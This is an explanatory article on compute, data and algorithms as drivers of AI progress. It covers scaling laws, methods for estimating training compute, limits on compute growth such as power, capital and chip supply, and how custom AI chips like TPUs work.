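# Compute, data and algorithms as drivers of AI progress, with custom chips, synthetic data and state-space models

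## What training compute, data and algorithms are, and how they combine

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers usually attribute the steady improvement of these systems to compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a network. Data is the material the network learns from. Algorithms are the methods for designing the network, adjusting it during training, and dividing compute between a bigger network and more data. A developer can build a better network by using more compute, gathering more or better data, or finding algorithms that make better use of both.

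Language models are the case that researchers have measured most closely, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

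A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Large models have tens or hundreds of billions of them. In training, software feeds the model a passage, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The loss measures the size of the error. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers report the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−2, about 13.5%. Lower is better, and small differences matter more than they seem to, because no model can get near zero loss on text that is partly unpredictable.

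Developers train a model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of varied data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or have it produce answers and reward the good ones, as judged by people's preferences or an automatic check of a mathematical answer (reinforcement learning). Running the finished model is called inference. Reasoning models use extra compute during inference because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the report, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference, so counting only pretraining compute misses a growing share of what drives progress.

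### The Transformer

Nearly all leading models use a network design called the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A Transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which transforms every vector separately, and an attention block, which moves information between tokens.

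An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per pair. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. In a sentence about a judge and a witness, the word "she" can therefore take most of its update from the noun it refers to.

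A text of n tokens has n queries and n keys, so the table of scores has n × n entries. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), the work of making queries, keys and values grows in proportion to n, while the scores and the weighted sums each take on the order of n²d operations, where d is the length of the vectors. Doubling the length of the text therefore quadruples the work for the scores and weighted sums. In a language model each token draws only on earlier ones, which roughly halves the table, but the work still grows with the square of n. But attention connects all positions in a fixed number of sequential steps, whereas the older recurrent networks processed a text one token at a time and so could not make full use of chips that do many calculations at once.

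Attention's arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length, but it is a small part of the total until the text is long. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the ratio of attention arithmetic to all other matrix arithmetic as T/(8D), where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the vectors. For a width of 8,192, attention adds an eighth to the other arithmetic at 8,192 tokens and equals it only at about 65,000 tokens.

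During inference, the model produces one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Those don't change, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates the cache's size for Llama 3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each of the model's 80 layers has 8 sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. At one byte per number, that is 2 × 8 × 128 × 80 = 163,840 bytes per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens then takes 5.3 gigabytes, compared with 70 for the parameters, and 240 such conversations at once take 1.3 terabytes. *All About Transformer Inference* also shows that memory speed limits how fast the model generates tokens, because the chip has to fetch a conversation's whole cache for every token it adds and does very little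 arithmetic on what it fetches.

A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single large feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The model can then hold many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope gave the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with about 700 billion parameters, of which some 37 billion are active for any one token. The design saves only arithmetic, because the hardware still has to hold all 700 billion parameters and, when it serves many users at once, fetch nearly all of them.

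### Counting training compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a Transformer the count follows from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Training then works backwards through the network, calculating how the loss depends on each layer's parameters and on its inputs. The result for the inputs is needed to continue the calculation one layer down. Each of these two calculations takes as many operations as the prediction did, which adds 4. Inference needs only the prediction, so it takes about 2N operations per token.

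Take 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3-70B:

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, calculates that using the same total compute takes about 44 days on 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

The 6ND rule closely matches published figures. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that European Commission guidelines give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and the rule gives the same result. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The rule gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, based on 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens.

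People make a few predictable mistakes when they use the rule to estimate training compute. For a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters; using the total for DeepSeek V3 would overstate its compute 19-fold. Very long training texts require the extra attention term. As usually applied, the rule covers pretraining but not post-training. FLOP, an amount of computation, is also easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip.

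### The scaling law, and why size and data grow together

C = 6ND tells a developer what a run costs. It does not say how good the model will be, or whether the money should go into parameters or tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, took up that question at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

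L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and it shrinks as the number of parameters grows. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. Because the two penalties add, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other only up to a point. With N fixed, the loss cannot fall below E + A/N^α, however much data is used.

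The numbers that Hoffmann's team first attached to the formula were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted them. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods in the same paper. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed values made things worse. The corrected version is

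L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Now fix the budget at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount DeepMind had spent on an earlier model called Gopher, and divide it in different ways. The formula and C = 6ND together give:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 1.2 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |
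| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 1.974 |
| 17.5 billion | 5.49 trillion | 313 | 0.132 | 0.046 | 1.995 |

The exact minimum is at about 72 billion parameters. It is easy to see why it falls near the middle. On a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The size penalty falls by α percent of itself and the data penalty rises by β percent of itself, so the loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

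α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Since α and β are almost the same, the two penalties must stay about equal as the budget grows. N and D must therefore grow at nearly the same rate, each roughly with the square root of C. A hundred times more compute calls for about 10.6 times the parameters and 9.4 times the tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the familiar rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter the same way, since the best ratio hardly changes with scale when the exponents are equal.

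This overturned the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. For ten times the compute, their results implied 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the schedule that shrinks each adjustment to the model over the course of training, which the earlier work had kept the same for short and long runs. They then tested their claim by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 60.0% for Gopher. They acknowledge that this compares just two large runs, and their data also suggested that, at high compute budgets, the best model size grows a little more slowly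 than their formula predicts.

"Optimal" here means the lowest loss for a given amount of *training* compute, but developers often want something else, such as a model that needs less compute to run. Llama 3-70B was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla ratio. By the corrected formula, the same training compute would have achieved the lowest loss with about 250 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion tokens, though the improvement would have been only 0.01 (this is a rough guide, because the coefficients come from older models and other data). That larger model would need three and a half times as much arithmetic for every token it produced. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such long training as a deliberate way to avoid this extra arithmetic. A forecaster who assumes 20 tokens per parameter will therefore underestimate how much data developers use.

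### Putting algorithms in the same unit

Compute is measured in FLOP and data in tokens. Better methods have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by the compute they save. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement. If a model trained with the improvement uses compute C, and matching its performance without the improvement would take an estimated compute C′, the gain is C′/C.

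Suppose the old method needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 3 × 10^24. The compute-equivalent gain is then 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 18.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It performs as well as a run three times as large with the old method.

Chinchilla is a real example, since the main change was how the compute budget was split between parameters and data. In the table above, the split with 280 billion parameters reaches a loss of 1.993. A well-divided run reaches the same loss with about 53% of the compute, a 1.9-fold gain in compute efficiency.

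Effective compute is measured relative to a reference point. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) choose a reference year and estimate how many parameters and tokens a model would have needed to perform as well with that year's methods. If newer methods make each parameter twice as effective and each token one and a half times as effective, effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Figures based on different reference years or methods are not directly comparable.

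Estimates of progress in "algorithms" usually include better training data too. Cleaner text lowers the compute needed for a given performance, as a better network design does, and the two effects cannot be separated in most estimates. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter, and it suspects that better data accounts for most of that progress. Adding a separate allowance for data quality to such an estimate would count data improvements twice.

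### What a forecaster has to answer

The sources of growth in compute are fairly easy to see. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* names more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips. Data grows as developers collect more of it, reuse it, or have models write it. Algorithmic progress is the hardest to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually infer it from whatever improvement the growth in compute leaves unexplained, so any error in measuring compute also causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

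Money, electricity and chip production limit how much compute can grow, the stock of useful text limits natural data, and new algorithms may get harder to find.

Many forecasts multiply gains from compute, data and algorithms together without comment. For example, they treat ten times the compute and three times the efficiency as thirty times the effective compute. This is true by definition for a single run and a single well-measured improvement, but multiplying gains over a longer period needs more care. The scaling law shows one way it can fail. If a developer has 15 trillion tokens and cannot get more or make better use of them, the corrected formula implies that the loss cannot fall below about 1.849, however much compute goes into a larger model.

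Improvements also overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a set of changes to small language models one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes combined produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

Some algorithmic improvements are also worth more in large runs than in small ones, so the gain depends on compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two in a tiny model and ten in an enormous one. *GATE* still uses effective compute as a useful simplification, which is defensible while compute is growing steadily. The simplification causes problems in forecasts where compute growth slows and algorithms are expected to drive progress alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual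 equation, capability = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, with an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as T is larger than A. If compute is frozen at T, capability rises without limit under the usual equation as algorithms improve, but stops at T² under the alternative.

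## How to measure the growth of training compute and find its limits

Meta published the amount of compute used to train its largest Llama 3 model, but for many other leading models the only figures are outsiders' estimates. Errors in those estimates can distort the growth rate calculated from them.

### Estimating an undisclosed run

When a developer gives the numbers of parameters and tokens, 6ND is enough. Otherwise an estimator can work from the hardware:

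C = chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of models, puts it at 30–50% for large training runs. Epoch prefers to calculate training compute from parameters and tokens when it can, because it then doesn't have to guess the utilization.

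GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, has to be estimated the second way. Epoch AI gives a range of 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and 90 to 165 days of training. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. With values near the middle of each range (63,000 chips, 122 days, 40% utilization):

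C = 63,000 × (122 × 86,400 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Using the low end of every range gives 0.9 × 10^26, and using the high end gives 7 × 10^26. The three inputs are unlikely to all be off in the same direction, so a fair error bar is about a factor of two either way.

A third method can be used for models about which almost nothing is public. It fits a curve relating compute to benchmark scores for models with known compute, then uses that curve to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for one DeepSeek model. For GPT-4.5, the method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a quarter of the hardware estimate and below the low end of its range. The hardware estimate is probably better, because the benchmark method underestimates compute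 for models that score badly for their size. GPT-4.5 may have been such a model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, respectively. Its guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the chips and training duration come from second-hand reports. Random errors of this size largely cancel in a trend fitted to dozens of models over several years, but not in a comparison of two particular models.

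Two mistakes are specific to the hardware method. One is using the wrong peak speed, since an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The other is applying pretraining utilization to reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of the time producing answers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilization of 15–35% for pretraining on an Nvidia chip slightly weaker than the H100, and 5–20% or less for reinforcement learning.

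Published estimates are worth checking in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours to train, and lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Together, these figures imply 57% utilization at 16-bit speed, a little above the usual range. This is unsurprising for an estimate based on vague company statements, but it suggests that even the first digit may be wrong.

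### The growth rates and what they measure

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5× a year since 2020. It counted a model as frontier if its training compute was among the five highest at the time of its release. Training cost was growing 3.5× a year, and chip performance per dollar was growing 1.49× a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5× a year.

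Annual growth in training compute should equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. These are 3.5× and 1.49×, which give 5.2×, in agreement with the compute estimate. This agreement is limited evidence because the compute series starts in 2020, while Epoch AI's price series covers only 2023 to 2025 and has a 90% interval of 36% to 66% growth a year. The growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch has also used a slower hardware trend of 1.35×, which would give 4.7×. Both results fall within the 4–6× interval for compute growth, so the check can detect only large errors.

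Older figures for the same quantities are lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended 4–5× a year for compute, after trying several ways of choosing which models to count. A forecaster who multiplies cost growth from one study by price-performance growth from another can easily get a rate of compute growth that matches neither study.

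The 2.5× figure measures annual growth in quarterly sales of new chips, not growth in the stock of chips in use. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, but only after a lag. Sales grew about 6× in 2023, and the world's stock still roughly tripled in 2025.

### A lab's total compute and its largest run

OpenAI is the only leading lab to have published its total capacity over several years. It reported this capacity as electrical power, with about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the number of H100 chips with the same computing capacity, which rose from 103,000 to 386,000 to 1.74 million, a 17-fold increase in two years. Power roughly tripled each year, and the rest of the increase came from chips that do more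 computation per watt.

Converting power to H100-equivalents depends heavily on which chips OpenAI rents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 with its share of servers and networking draws about 1,450 watts, while Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and does 2.53 times the work. A 1.9-gigawatt fleet would therefore amount to 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it were all H100s and 2.3 million if all GB200s. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's purchases mirrored Nvidia's sales a few months earlier, and gets a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives 1.64 million, which is within that interval.

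Little of this capacity goes into the final training runs of released models. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the research and development spending, or about 7% of the total. The rest of the research and development spending paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and inference.

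A lab's total training compute can therefore grow while its largest run shrinks, and this happened at OpenAI in 2025. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new reinforcement-learning methods, which let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Until about September 2024, developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch's illustration, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million.

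OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training tasks than it had time for while Anthropic was ahead in coding. Its total spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, so although GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, the whole project probably did not.

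Epoch expected the dip to be temporary, and the arithmetic supports that. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, the rate Epoch cites, it equals pretraining after eight months. Further growth in post-training would then raise the total substantially. *GPT 6*, a page that assumes OpenAI's next model is GPT-6, reports that chief executive Sam Altman said in March 2026 that the company was training the model at its first site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch estimates that the site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the time. Running them for a hundred days at 40% utilization would supply 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the central estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore had enough compute to exceed that estimate, but this does not establish how much it used.

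The 5× rate applies to the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best ones. By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models had been trained with less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

### How long a run can last

Epoch AI divides the annual growth in training compute since 2018 into 1.41× from faster chips, 1.69× from more chips and 1.53× from longer runs. These multiply to 3.6× a year, below the directly measured 4.2×, because the records for many models lack one of the three. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth and have the clearest limit.

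The argument for a limit is economic. Suppose a developer must release a model on a fixed date and is choosing when to start training. Starting earlier gives more days of training. Starting later gives better chips and better algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length t achieves effective compute proportional to

t × e^(−gt)

which is largest at t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×:

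g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, so t ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Frontier training runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020, and at that pace they would reach the limit of useful length around May 2027. The 90% interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improve by 2× a year, the best run length is 12 months, and if they improve by 6× a year, it is under 6 months.

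The model also assumes that a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. Epoch thinks engineers can add new chips partway through, which weakens the case for waiting. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers care about more than getting the most compute for their money by a deadline. Nine months is best read as the point where longer runs stop being an easy way to increase training compute.

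If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of 5×. To stay at 5×, developers would have to add chips faster.

### Construction, electricity and distributed training

More chips need more data centers, and one that draws a gigawatt takes 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch's November figures. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI (the merged SpaceX and xAI) and has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Running the whole site for 8.6 months at 40% utilization would give about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 27 times the compute used to train Grok 4. At 5× a year that is two years' growth, so the size of the largest data center did not yet limit the largest run in late 2026. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes the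 same point with an older site, reporting that by December 2025 a single data center could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The largest run is limited instead by the other work that a lab wants to do on the same chips.

However, the sites planned for the next year or so suggest a slowdown. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would grow from 1.5 million in November 2026 to about 6 million by January 2028. The largest site Epoch expects by then is Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, at 3.7 million. Since a site of this size takes about two years to build, an unexpected larger one would probably have to be under construction already, although owners can expand existing sites or fill them with newer chips more quickly.

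The usual reply is that a training run need not fit in one building. OpenAI has already split one, for GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had the compute available, so the company had to train across several. Splitting a run requires fast links between sites and software that tolerates failures, because the parts of the model have to keep exchanging their adjustments.

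Distributed training also eases the electricity problem, because each region's grid has to supply only part of the load. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated that a network of US data centers could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts by 2030, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, it will reach 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in mid-2030, so the trend can continue until then only if the available power is near the top of the estimated range. A developer could go further by paying for new power stations, provided it planned three to five years ahead.

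### Capital

Large technology companies' capital spending is close to the cash their operations generate. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI that year at nearly $700 billion, some of which goes to leases and power contracts for later years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, growth depends on borrowing, new investors or much higher revenue from AI.

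Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, and the compute a dollar buys has been growing 49% a year, so new capacity grows about 2.5× a year (1.7 × 1.49). For new capacity to grow 4× a year instead, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year (4 ÷ 1.49). At that rate, spending would rise from a plausible $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 7% of today's world output.

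The cost of a single training run reaches the same limit a little later. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. At 3.5× growth per year, that would rise to about $74 billion in four years, well above the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on *all* its compute in 2026.

### The labs' share of world compute

OpenAI has increased its compute 4× a year, faster than the industry as a whole, by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and less a year earlier. Most of the world's AI chips were used for other work, such as choosing the advertisements and videos on Meta's services or running smaller companies' models.

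A share cannot pass 100%, and long before that the lab has to outbid everyone else. Start from 12.5%, the middle of Epoch's range. If the lab's compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 2.5×, the share grows 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6× a year. It reaches half when 1.6^t = 4, which is after 2.9 years, near the end of 2028. The answer is quite sensitive to the two rates:

| Lab's growth per year | World's growth per year | Growth of share per year | Years from 12.5% to 50% |
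|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.60× | 2.9 |
| 4× | 3× | 1.33× | 4.8 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 1.20× | 7.6 |

The middle row uses the growth of the world's stock of compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. Compute grows faster than spending when chips improve, unless rental prices rise, as they did in 2026.

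Projecting one lab's growth in isolation makes the limit look further away than it is, because the labs share the same supply of chips. Epoch's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. If all five expanded their share by 1.6× a year, they would need nearly every AI chip in the world by the end of 2027. Some of them will have to grow more slowly, and a lab that keeps up the old pace will do so partly by taking share from the others. An early example is Anthropic's 2026 deal to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

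Once a lab can no longer increase its share of the world's chips, its compute can grow only as fast as total production. Over three years, growth of 4× a year multiplies compute by 64, while growth of 2.5× a year multiplies it by about 16. The compute used in the lab's largest training run can grow faster than the lab's total for a while if the lab moves chips from experiments and customers to that run, but the run's share of the lab's chips is also limited. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* makes this argument about training clusters, whose computing power has grown 2.4× a year, close to the 2.3× growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips.

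Distributed training doesn't ease this limit, because it combines existing chips without adding any. Faster construction helps, but the gain is mostly one-time. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, cut the time between delivery and use from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. If the whole industry put its chips into use three months sooner, operational capacity growing at 2.5× a year would jump by about 26% and then continue growing at 2.5× a year. To raise that rate, chipmakers would have to expand production faster each year, and their customers would have to pay for the extra chips.

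Even if spending stayed flat, each year's purchases would add to the stock of compute, newer chips would do more per dollar, and labs could keep training new models on the compute they had, so these limits do not imply a sudden stop. Epoch concludes that 4× growth cannot continue once the headroom is used up unless AI itself speeds up the economy enough to pay for it.

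## How custom AI chips work and how to compare them

Estimating a training run's compute from its hardware requires the chip's peak speed and utilization, which both depend on how the chip works. The examples so far have used Nvidia's H100, but Google, Amazon and OpenAI also design their own chips. The peak speed on a specification sheet is a poor guide to how much computation those chips do in practice.

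### Why a specialized chip can be faster

Nearly all of a Transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers, so each number is used in n multiplications, in an order that designers know in advance. A general-purpose processor has to handle any program, so it uses much of its area and power to fetch instructions, choose which to run next and move numbers in and out of storage. A chip that does little except multiply matrices needs less area and power for these tasks, which leaves room for more multipliers.

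Nvidia's GPUs began as graphics chips. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how Nvidia has added AI hardware in every generation since 2017, starting with matrix multipliers called Tensor Cores. A custom chip therefore competes with GPUs that already multiply matrices well. Its owner can still gain by designing the memory and network for one kind of work and by not paying Nvidia's profit margin.

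### A systolic array, step by step

The core of a Google TPU is a systolic array, a grid of cells that each do one multiplication and one addition per step. In a weight-stationary array, each cell holds one weight while the inputs stream past.

For example, suppose a 2 × 2 grid holds the weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and receives two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first number of each input enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one step later. Inputs move right and sums move down.

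| Step | Top left (1) | Top right (2) | Bottom left (3) | Bottom right (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = 31 | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = 46 |

The bottom row outputs (23, 34) for the first input and (31, 46) for the second. The array reads each weight and each input number from memory once, and the intermediate sums pass straight to the cell below. The cells are idle half the time here because the grid has to fill and drain. Processing m consecutive inputs takes m + 2 steps, so 100 inputs would keep the cells busy 98% of the time.

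Bigger grids reuse each number more. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) report in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that TPUs had 128 × 128 grids until the fifth generation. Since the sixth, they have had 256 × 256 grids, which do 65,536 multiplications per step. But the compiler has to pad smaller matrices with zeros, and the cells spend time multiplying those zeros. The attention vectors of Llama 3 8B have 128 numbers, half the width of the newer grid, so the attention multiplications can use at most 50% of it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has vectors of 64 numbers, which lowers the limit to 25%. A GPU works on small tiles and loses almost no capacity in either case.

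### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its rough size, and fraction bits that set its exact value. FP8 most often has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. FP4 has two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

Chips make such a coarse format usable by storing one shared scale for each small block of numbers. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share one power of two. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.52. With a scale of 1/8, the weights 0.52, −0.34, 0.11 and 0.05 are stored as 4, −3, 1 and 0.5, which represent 0.5, −0.375, 0.125 and 0.0625. The scale takes 8 bits per block, so each weight takes 4.25 bits in total.

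Halving the number of bits per value halves the memory traffic and lets multipliers take up less space on the chip. In Google's newest training chip, the 4-bit format FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix unit. Google says large models keep their accuracy in FP4, but Ibarra and colleagues note that models run on Nvidia GPUs lose quality in FP4 compared with FP8. Developers keep parts of a training calculation in higher precision, so a peak FP4 figure overstates training speed.

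### On-chip memory and links between chips

A model's weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The processor has a small amount of SRAM, which is much faster but takes up chip area. Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, has 288 GB of HBM and 384 MB of SRAM, so it has 750 times more HBM than SRAM.

Vahdat writes in Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* that this SRAM holds a model's whole active working set. But Llama 3-70B needs 163,840 bytes of KV cache per token, so 384 MB holds about 2,300 tokens, or one short conversation. The claim can be true only if many chips share the cache or the model has a much smaller one.

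Cerebras makes the heaviest use of SRAM, on chips the size of a plate. Edwards (2026) reports in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* that an OpenAI coding model runs on them at more than 1,000 tokens per second.

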